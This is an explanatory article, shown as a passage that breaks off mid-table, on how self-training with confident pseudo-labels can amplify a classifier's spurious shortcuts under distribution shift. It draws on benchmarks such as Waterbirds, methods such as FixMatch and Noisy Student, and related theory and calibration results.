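# Self-training on confident pseudo-labels under distribution shift, and how it can amplify a learned shortcut

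## Pseudo-labels, distribution shift and shortcuts

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own labels. The model first learns from examples that people have labelled, then labels new examples and continues training on those. The method is cheap because unlabelled data are usually more plentiful than human labels, and engineers often use it to adapt a model to data unlike the data it started from. But the model's labels contain its errors, and if those errors follow a pattern, training on them can strengthen the pattern.

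A program might be trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. In its labelled training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. In a second, unlabelled set, each kind of bird appears equally often against either background. If the program has learned only to classify birds by their background, it will score 95% on the first set and 50% on the second. If it then labels the second set and trains on those labels, it will be trained to call every gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. The new labels will match the background in every photograph, whereas 5% of the original labels did not.

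In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a pair of sets, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Waterbirds has become a standard test case, and most of the subject's terms apply well to it.

### From logits to pseudo-labels

The labelled photographs are the *source data*. The unlabelled ones, which come from a different distribution, are the *target data*, and the program has to work on these. The program is a *classifier*, a function that takes an input (here, the pixels) and returns one of a fixed list of classes.

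A neural-network classifier gets to its answer in two steps. First it computes one real number for each class, the *logit*. Then a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into *class probabilities*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These are positive and add up to one. Logits of 3 for waterbird and 0 for landbird give a waterbird probability of about 95%; logits of 6 and 0 give 99.8%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. The formula doesn't use the true label, so whether confidence tracks correctness is an empirical question.

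A *pseudo-label* is a training label that a model, not a person, has given to an example. Most versions of self-training discard pseudo-labels whose confidence is below a threshold.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

A feature is any property of the input that a model can extract and use. The bird's shape and plumage are a *core feature*, which determines the right label in both source and target data. The background is a *spurious feature*, which goes with the label in the source data but not in the target data. A *shortcut* is a model's learned reliance on a spurious feature. A spurious feature is a property of the data, and a model can encounter one in training without coming to rely on it much.

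Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background suggests the right label in the *aligned groups* (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land) and the wrong label in the *conflicting groups* (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted the groups as in the training data, but 60.0% on the worst group. The problem didn't show in training accuracy either, because the model classified every training photograph correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Another ordinarily trained model, in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023),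 scored 98.1% on the training mix of the four groups, 88.1% on an even mix, and 70.7% on the worst group.

Neither network relied only on the background, since it would then have scored zero on the conflicting groups. Real classifiers use a mix of features, and self-training depends on how much they rely on each. The worst group, usually waterbirds on land, is also harder to classify because waterbirds are the rarer class. If 56 photographs are 5% of the waterbirds, there are only about 1,120 waterbirds, under a quarter of the training set. A classifier that favours the more common class will fail on the same photographs as one that relies on the background.

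### What kind of shift this is

"Distribution shift" covers any difference between source and target data, and different kinds of shift need different remedies. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) define the kind at issue here in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They split the input into two parts, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The core part $x_1$ determines the label $y$ in the target data. The spurious part $x_2$ correlates with $y$ in the source data but is independent of both $x_1$ and $y$ in the target data. Their example from outside image recognition is a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, in which race correlates with the outcome only because of how the sample was selected.

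By contrast, image corruption such as blur, sensor noise or heavy compression removes detail from both the bird and the background, but gulls still appear over the sea. A classifier with a shortcut may do worse on corrupted photographs, even though the background indicates the correct label as often as before.

A change in class proportions also leaves the shortcut intact. Suppose waterbirds fall from a quarter of all photographs to a twentieth, while 95% of each kind of bird still appear against the usual background. The background rule is still right 95% of the time. The classifier's output probabilities still reflect the old proportions, but an engineer who knows the new ones can correct for this by reweighting.

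Much of the older theory of adaptation assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail when the source data contain a correlation that the target data lack. For example, suppose a photograph shows a bird over water, but the bird is too small to identify. Going by the Waterbirds proportions, such a bird is a waterbird about 85% of the time in the source data, but about 23% of the time in target data with the same share of waterbirds and unrelated backgrounds. The best guess for the same photograph therefore changes from waterbird to landbird, and reweighting the source photographs by how typical they are of the target set cannot correct this.

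### The test beds

Three datasets recur throughout the research, and all three record the spurious feature for each example. This lets researchers compute worst-group accuracy, which they could not do with truly unlabelled target data.

The *Waterbirds* training set has the 95-to-5 split, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels.

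The task in *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity portraits, is to tell blond from dark hair. The spurious feature is gender, since few of the blond people are men; blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This correlation occurs naturally in the data. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy on this task and 41.1% on the worst group.

*Colored MNIST* consists of handwritten digits tinted red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. It comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how it is built. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly scores 75%. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Later papers often use an easier variant with clean labels, a 95-to-5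 colour split in training and an even split in testing. The two versions are not interchangeable, because colour in the original predicts the label better than the digit does during training, then usually indicates the wrong label in the test set. In the variant, the digit is always the better predictor, and colour is uninformative in testing.

### Why ordinary training picks up a shortcut

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, on the source data. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the correct label for 95% of the source images, and nothing in the loss indicates that it will stop working as a predictor. This explains why a network would use the background at all, but not why it would rely on the background more than on the bird, which is the better predictor.

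Researchers therefore separate two properties of a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), following earlier work, defines *predictivity* as the probability that the feature gives the right label, which is 0.95 for the Waterbirds background. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, and it has no single agreed formula. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues with two features that were equally predictive but differed in availability. Each image combined a simple handwritten digit (0 or 1) with a photograph (a car or a truck), and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph with another did not change their predictions, and using larger networks or ensembles did not fix the problem.

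Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mechanism. They work with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix recording how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In the idealised case of a very wide network, the error along the $i$-th eigenvector of that matrix shrinks with training time $t$ as

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. Directions with large eigenvalues are learned first. For linear networks on clustered data, Lim and colleagues prove that the features of the large clusters have the large eigenvalues, and in a biased dataset the large clusters are the aligned groups. These features also keep more influence on the output after training has converged. On Waterbirds and CelebA the authors found the same ordering in a ResNet-18: the shortcut had lower predictivity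 than the true label and higher availability. They picked out the shortcut by inspecting what the trained network had in fact predicted, however, so this part of the work describes a choice already made and does not forecast one.

Simpler measurements also show the order of learning. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The remaining 299 passes raised worst-group accuracy by 53 points.

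How much data the network sees also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: the network settles on whichever predictor gives the shortest total description of itself and the training labels. With $N$ examples, a predictor $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of its own description and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfection costs. A shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The core feature overtakes it once

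$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

If the core feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per label, the shortcut gives the shorter total description when there are fewer than 20,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on a variant of Colored MNIST. They estimated $L$ from the excess loss a network accumulates while learning from one feature alone, so "simple" means learnable from few examples. Then they trained networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the size at which reliance switched from one feature to another. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. With noisier colours, networks switched to digits at smaller dataset sizes, as the formula implies. More data did not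 always help. When the images also carried a watermark that was hard to learn but highly predictive in training, networks with enough data switched from relying on the digit to relying on the watermark.

The theory treats the features as cleanly separable, which is not quite true of backgrounds and birds. It still suggests what to expect of a source classifier trained on Waterbirds, which has a few thousand photographs and few exceptions to the background rule.

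### Where self-training came from

In *Self-Training: A Survey*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) count self-training among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. They trace it to work such as Scudder's 1965 analysis of the error rates of pattern-recognition machines that adapt to their own decisions.

Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, gave the method an influential form. The task was to identify the sense of a word in a text, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. Out of 7,538 occurrences of "plant", he labelled the 82 that appeared with "life" as living things and the 106 that appeared with "manufacturing" as factories. A classifier trained on those 2% found further clues ("animal", "equipment"), labelled the occurrences whose sense it could predict with a probability above a threshold,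 and was trained again on the enlarged set. Over twelve words, the best version, which also used the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document, averaged 96.5% accuracy. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples without using that tendency reached 96.1%.

Yarowsky's procedure could drop an example if its probability later fell below the threshold, and he found it largely self-correcting. But he also saw that a strong misleading clue could become entrenched as evidence for the wrong sense. To remove such clues, he widened the window of surrounding words partway through and varied the threshold at random.

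*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the approach to deep networks, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits it as the first paper to do so for images. Lee's network treated its most probable class for each unlabelled image as the true label. It used no confidence threshold and recomputed these labels at every update. With 600 labelled handwritten digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

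Lee's labelled and unlabelled digits came from the same source, and so did Yarowsky's sentences. Under the shift that Chen and colleagues study, the first classifier's mistakes depend on the input, as the background rule's mistakes depend on the background, rather than being scattered noise that more training might average out. Without further assumptions, self-training can reinforce these mistakes.

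## How confidence-thresholded self-training works

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the source data.
2. Run it on the target data and compute the class probabilities for every example.
3. Keep each example whose highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, and use its most probable class as the pseudo-label.
4. Train a classifier on the source data and the pseudo-labelled examples together.
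5. Return to step 2 with the new classifier. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when no further examples reach the threshold.

The *teacher* is the model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and the *student* is the model trained on them. They are often the same network at different points in training. *Coverage* is the share of target examples for which the teacher's confidence reaches the threshold.

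Step 4 minimises a loss with two parts. Let $(x_i, y_i)$ be the $m$ source examples and $u_j$ the $n$ target examples. The teacher gives $u_j$ the class probabilities $q_{j,k}$, of which the highest belongs to class $\hat{y}_j$, and the student's probabilities are $p_\theta$. The loss is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_k q_{j,k} \ge \tau\right]\bigl(-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid u_j)\bigr)$$

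The first part is ordinary training on human labels. In the second, the selection indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the teacher's confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a discarded example adds nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels.

If the teacher's logits for the gull in the bamboo forest are 0 for waterbird and 4 for landbird, softmax gives a landbird probability of 98.2%. With $\tau = 0.95$, the photograph enters the training set labelled as a landbird. A student that gives landbird the same probability has a loss of 0.018 on it. A student that has begun to classify the gull correctly, with a waterbird probability of 60%, has a loss of 0.92, and training pushes it back towards landbird. If the landbird logit had been 2, the confidence would have been 88.1% and the photograph would not have entered the training set.

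Implementations differ in whether they revise a pseudo-label after assigning it. In the classical version that Amini and colleagues describe, an example leaves the unlabelled pool once it has a pseudo-label, so an early mistake stays in the training set. Most deep-learning versions recompute the labels, so a mistake can disappear if the model changes its prediction.

### FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which became a common baseline, added data augmentation to this loop, altering images in ways that should not change their class. The model assigns the pseudo-label from a weakly altered copy of the image, flipped half the time and shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height. It then has to predict that label from a strongly distorted copy, with a patch blanked out. In the loss above, $q_j$ comes from the weak copy and $p_\theta$ from the strong one. The threshold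 is 0.95 throughout, and the model relabels each batch of images as it trains on them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 49.78% and FixMatch 5.07%. When Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong distortion with a second weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing. They kept the same confidence threshold, so the threshold could not keep training stable without the strong distortion.

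FixMatch's accuracy also depended on which images were labelled. With one labelled image per class, it reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were typical of their class, but stayed at 10% when they were outliers. As in Lee's experiments, the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source.

### Thresholds and relabelling

A higher threshold trades coverage for accuracy. *CoVar* (2026) shows this on PASCAL VOC, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. As the threshold rises, the surviving pseudo-labels become more accurate but far fewer remain, so no fixed value gives both high accuracy and high coverage. In FixMatch, accuracy mattered more than coverage. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 did little harm, and a low threshold raised the error by more than 1.5 percentage points. Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025), in *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling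 for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, reached the same general conclusion under distribution shift, with target data arriving as a stream and possibly containing new classes. They also found that cross-entropy, the $-\log$ loss used above, tolerates wrong pseudo-labels less well than a contrastive loss, which pulls similar examples together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. Cross-entropy did better only when the labels were close to perfect.

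A fixed threshold of 0.95 admits few unlabelled examples early in training and more as the network's confidence rises, so the weight of the pseudo-labels increases without any schedule. A percentile rule directly sets the share of examples admitted. Amini and colleagues describe a method that admits the most confident 20% of the unlabelled examples in the first round, 40% in the second, and so on until it has admitted them all. Such a rule admits its full quota even when the confidences are unreliable. Later methods such as Dash and FlexMatch change the threshold during training, and some set a separate one for each class.

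Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labelled images for each of its hundred classes. Average accuracy rose, but while some classes improved from 60% to 80%, others fell from 15% to zero. The classifier's initial weaknesses had grown even though the data had not shifted. The paper's remedy gives the network two output layers. One produces the pseudo-labels and trains only on human labels. The other trains on the pseudo-labels, which improves the internal features that both layers share, and is discarded after training. This keeps wrong pseudo-labels from directly corrupting the layer that made them. It offers less protection against a shortcut, because the human labels in the source data are themselves correlated with the background.

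Self-training methods also differ in when they relabel data. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019), a teacher finishes training on labelled images before it labels anything, and a new student then trains on a fixed set of pseudo-labels. The student becomes the next teacher. Over three such rounds, accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, rose from 87.6% to 88.1% to 88.4%, the last step with a larger share of unlabelled images in each batch. Xie and colleagues argue that a model that labels data from the start of its own training does so when it is least accurate. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) falls between these two approaches. It splits the unlabelled data into batches and updates the classifier after labelling each one, which helps only if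 the updates improve the classifier that labels the later batches.

### Why a student can improve on its own labels

The teacher produces all of the student's pseudo-labels, so a student that can copy the teacher exactly gains nothing from training on them. Amini and colleagues note that a classifier that labels all the unlabelled data at once and retrains on the result performs the same as before.

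*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives two short proofs of this. The first concerns *hard* labels, which name one class, as in the loss above. A linear classifier predicts from the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a large positive number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes them all more confident. Since the classifier already agrees with its own labels, this scaling alone minimizes the loss, and the student makes the same predictions as the teacher with higher confidence.

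The second proof concerns *soft* labels, which keep the teacher's full list of probabilities. For each example the student then minimises

$$-\sum_{k} q_{j,k} \log p_\theta(k \mid u_j)$$

and the minimum lies exactly at $p_\theta = q_j$. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has no reason to move. Hard labels at least create a pull towards certainty, which makes training on them a close relative of entropy minimisation.

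So the improvement has to come from something that keeps the student from copying the teacher. Xie and colleagues tested this by removing the student's noise, which consisted of image augmentation, dropout (switching off random units of the network) and stochastic depth (skipping random layers). With 1.3 million unlabelled images and a teacher that scored 83.3% on ImageNet, the student reached 83.9% with noise and 83.2% without it. With 130 million images and a teacher at 84.0%, the figures were 85.1% and 84.3%. Xie and colleagues attribute the small gain without noise in the larger experiment to the randomness of the training procedure itself. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered accuracy. The method works because the student has to match, under noise, the labels that the teacher produced without it.

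Regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data, has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues found that it remains important in self-training even with more data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it matters less as data accumulate. They rotated handwritten digits in steps of three degrees, up to 60 degrees, and self-trained a model at each step. With 2,000 images, accuracy at 60 degrees was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without. With 20,000 images, it was 87.4% and 55.1%.

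The evidence on hard and soft labels is mixed. In Kumar and colleagues' main experiment with rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with hard labels and 44.1% with soft labels. Xie and colleagues found that both worked, with soft labels slightly better on unlabelled images unlike the training set. The difference may be due to the heavy noise they added to the student, which meant that training on either kind of label would change it. Sohn and colleagues tried *sharpening*, a halfway option that pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and found that it made little difference once they used a confidence threshold.

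The student can also be larger than its teacher or start from fresh random weights. But none of these changes adds information about the true labels. They make the student's predictions differ from the teacher's on some examples, and whether those are the examples the teacher got wrong depends on the data and the augmentation. Flipping or shifting a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest keeps both the gull and the bamboo in the picture, so a student can give every copy the same label by using either one.

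### When correct labels spread

The traditional justification for self-training is the *cluster assumption* that examples of the same class lie close together and few examples lie between classes. If this holds, a good decision boundary runs through the sparse region between classes, most mistakes lie near it, and a confidence threshold removes them.

Photographs in the Waterbirds dataset have at least two sparse regions, one between the kinds of bird and one between the kinds of scene. A boundary between water and land scenes passes through few photographs, just as a boundary between gulls and woodpeckers does, so the clusters in the data may not match the classes.

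Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced the cluster picture with a condition that they could use in a proof. Two examples are *neighbours* if some augmentation of one, give or take a small change to the pixels, coincides with some augmentation of the other. For a set $V$ of examples, let $\mathcal{N}(V)$ be the set of all their neighbours. Class $i$, with distribution $P_i$, satisfies $(a, c)$-*expansion* if

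$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a$$

The neighbours of any small part of a class make up at least $c$ times as much of the class as that part does. A second condition, *separation*, requires that augmentation seldom turn an example of one class into an example of another. Let $\mu$ be the share of examples that it can change in this way.

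The student in this analysis minimises a weighted sum of how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels and how often its prediction changes under augmentation. To see why it corrects mistakes, suppose that it repeats the teacher's error on a set $V$. To stay consistent, it must then give the same wrong answer on the neighbours of $V$. By expansion, those neighbours include more examples that the teacher labelled correctly than there are examples in $V$. The student would have to contradict all of those correct labels to keep the wrong ones, so giving up the wrong ones lowers its objective.

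The theorem needs the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class. It also needs expansion by a factor $\bar{c}$ greater than 3 for sets up to the size of the largest mislabelled share, $\bar{a}$. With $c = \min\{1/\bar{a}, \bar{c}\}$, the student's error satisfies

$$\text{Err(student)} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(teacher)} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class and neighbourhoods are six times as large as the sets they surround, then $c = 6$ and the bound is 4% plus $2.4\mu$. At $c = 3$, the factor multiplying the teacher's error is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem covers training on every pseudo-label, without a confidence threshold.

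Wei and colleagues argue that expansion is realistic for images. They searched the whole range of images that a generator could produce and found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours. The nearest images in a finite training set were much further away, so the expansion condition applies to the underlying distribution, not the sample.

A shortcut can violate both the limit on mislabelling and the expansion condition. In the target photographs of Waterbirds, half of each kind of bird appears on the unusual background, so a teacher that goes only by the background mislabels half of each class, which is more than the limit of a third. A teacher with a weaker shortcut can meet that limit but still fail the expansion condition. Suppose it mislabels 40% of the waterbirds on land, as a network with 60% accuracy on that group does, and none of those on water. The mistakes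 then make up 20% of all waterbirds, and their neighbours would have to make up more than 60% to satisfy the condition. But if the augmentations leave the background recognisable, the neighbours of waterbirds on land are all waterbirds on land, which make up only 50% of the class, so the correct labels on water cannot spread to the mistakes on land.

By the same arithmetic, the condition can hold only if the teacher labels more than two thirds of the conflicting group correctly. Wei and colleagues mention a relaxed version of their assumption that requires less expansion, which would lower this threshold. Even then, correct labels would have to spread from within the conflicting group. An augmentation that masks the background would change this, because it would make an image of a bird over water and an image of the same bird over land neighbours.

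### When the shift comes in small steps

Another way to keep the teacher accurate is to give it an easier set to label first. In *gradual domain adaptation*, the engineer self-trains on unlabelled data from a series of stages between source and target, one stage at a time.

Kumar and colleagues tested self-training on classifying gender in portraits of American high-school students. The source data were the first 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, and the target data came from 1969 to 1973. A network that was 98% accurate on held-out early photographs scored 75.3% on the late ones. Self-training directly on the target photographs raised this to 76.9%, and self-training on all the unlabelled years at once raised it to 78.9%. Gradual self-training, which goes through the years in order, raised it to 83.8%. The order mattered far more for digits rotated from upright to about 60 degrees, where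 direct self-training scored 33.0% and gradual self-training scored 87.9%.

Their theory explains this with a margin argument. A regularised linear classifier keeps most examples at least a distance $1/R$ from its boundary, where $R$ caps the size of its weights. If no example moves further than $\rho < 1/R$ between one stage and the next, most examples stay on the correct side, most pseudo-labels are right, and the student can re-establish the distance. For an old stage $P$ and a new stage $Q$, with $n$ unlabelled examples,

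$$L(\text{student}, Q) \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\text{teacher}, P) + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $L$ is a loss between 0 and 1, and $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind could reach on $Q$. The factor in front is at least 2, so over many stages the guarantee weakens exponentially. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases where the loss really does grow that fast. They also showed that self-training can double a classifier's loss when the data have not shifted at all.

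He, Wang and colleagues (2024) later proved a much tighter bound and concluded that the intermediate stages should be evenly spaced along the shortest path between the source and target distributions. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026) added the confidence threshold to the theory in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, presented at the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS. Their bound has separate terms for coverage and for the error rate among accepted pseudo-labels in each round, and both accumulate only logarithmically under the conditions they assume. The paper also gives the first theoretical justification for percentile thresholds, which fix coverage and reduce the error among accepted labels. However, controlling that error requires assumptions about the confidence scores, such as calibration, which means that predictions made with 95%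 confidence are right 95% of the time. A teacher that learned the background rule from the source photographs can violate this assumption, because it can be 95% confident on target photographs while being right on half of them.

In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a shift is small when each example moves only a little, not when only a few examples change. They tested this distinction on the rotated digits by mixing in a growing share of digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, instead of turning all the digits a little at each stage. The overall mix still changed little from one stage to the next, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training.

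When a spurious correlation fades, the change is of this second kind. Suppose 5% of gulls are photographed over land in one year, 10% in the next and 15% in the third. The proportions change slowly, but a gull over land looks no more like a gull over water in the second year than in the first, so a teacher that classifies by background will mislabel it every year. Intermediate data like these do not meet the small-steps condition, as they would if the appearance of the examples drifted, for instance because cameras aged or hairstyles changed.

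### Results on real shifts

WILDS is a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts, such as those between hospitals, between regions photographed by satellite, and between wildlife cameras. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and tested three forms of self-training on them. In the table, "Pseudo-Label" is Lee's 2013 method with a confidence threshold. All the numbers were measured on shifted data, and higher is better. The last column shows results for networks trained with the true labels of the extra data, where these existed.

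| Dataset and measure | No unlabelled data | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours, accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | – |
| FMoW: land use, accuracy in worst region | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam: animal species, macro F1 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
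| OGB-MolPCBA: molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – | 69.4 |
| Amazon: reviews, accuracy at 10th percentile of users | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – | 56.4 |

Self-training clearly helped in two cases out of seven, both with Noisy Student. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, Pseudo-Label lost 14 points. On the hospitals it had been trained on, it scored 91.3%, against 90.6% for ordinary training, so anyone using the usual check on held-out source data would have chosen Pseudo-Label. Results on this dataset varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for ordinary training and 8 for Pseudo-Label.

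Bad implementation doesn't fully explain the failures, because the same FixMatch code beat ordinary training when the shift was from photographs to sketches, a standard test in earlier research. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the harm came from relabelling at every step, which FixMatch does from the start of training, whereas Noisy Student first trains a teacher to completion. Noisy Student lost its main source of improvement on data with no good augmentations, such as molecules. On iWildCam, the unlabelled pictures came from cameras that were in neither the source nor the target data, which may be why no method helped there.

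The benchmark measures accuracy and does not record which features the networks used. Stain colour differs between hospitals, and randomly varying the colours in training helped raise accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0% even without unlabelled data. Networks trained without that augmentation plausibly relied on colour, but the experiments do not establish that self-training increased any such reliance.

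These results are from 2021, and engineers now usually start from much larger pretrained networks. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that such networks still benefit from unlabelled images if the method suits them. Its method combines pseudo-labels from several pretrained models and adjusts only a small part of the network. The paper studied learning with few labels, not the distribution shifts in WILDS.

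In a more recent test on Camelyon17, *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) used pseudo-labels more cautiously. It trained networks on three hospitals and used fixed soft pseudo-labels for a fifth hospital only to choose which saved version of the network to keep. In one run, the version that performed best on source data scored 69.5% at the fifth hospital, compared with 75.7% for the version chosen with pseudo-labels and 86.1% for the version chosen with true labels. In another run, pseudo-labels and true labels led to the same choice. Wrong pseudo-labels can still lead to a poor choice, but they cannot feed back into the next round of labels because the network never trains on them.

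## What confidence certifies when the model uses a shortcut

Self-training keeps confident pseudo-labels because confident predictions tend to be right more often than others. This is true on average, but the tendency can weaken or even reverse in groups where a shortcut misleads the classifier.

*Confidence* is a property of a single prediction. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy over a whole set of predictions. *Correctness within a group* is accuracy on one part of that set, such as waterbirds on land. A classifier can be confident and well calibrated over the whole set and still mislabel nearly every example in a group where the shortcut conflicts with the true label.

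### Calibration is an average

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the *expected calibration error*.

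Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are usually overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Often the best remedy was *temperature scaling*, which multiplies all the logits by one positive number, chosen on held-out labelled examples. The method assumes that those examples come from the same distribution as the test data, but source and target data come from different distributions.

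Even without a shift, a classifier can be well calibrated overall and still fail on some groups. A Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background and is 95% confident in every prediction would have zero calibration error on the source photographs, although its accuracy would be 100% in the aligned groups and zero in the conflicting ones. Its calibration error would rise to 0.45 on the target photographs, which a calibration check on source data would not reveal.

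Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) measured a similar gap in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and uses a threshold to make the set contain the right one with a stated probability, here 90%. With an ordinarily trained classifier on Waterbirds, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. This did not violate the guarantee, which applies only to the average. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so the sets could have missed the right label for all of them and still reached 90% overall by containing it for 92.3% of the other images.

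### What a threshold does to the worst group

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on confidence thresholds. In *selective classification*, a model predicts only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by leaving an X-ray to a doctor. Self-training selects pseudo-labels the same way, so the findings apply to the labels a teacher passes on.

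Jones and colleagues trained ordinary networks on five datasets with known spurious features. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured each group's accuracy on the remaining predictions.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
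| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

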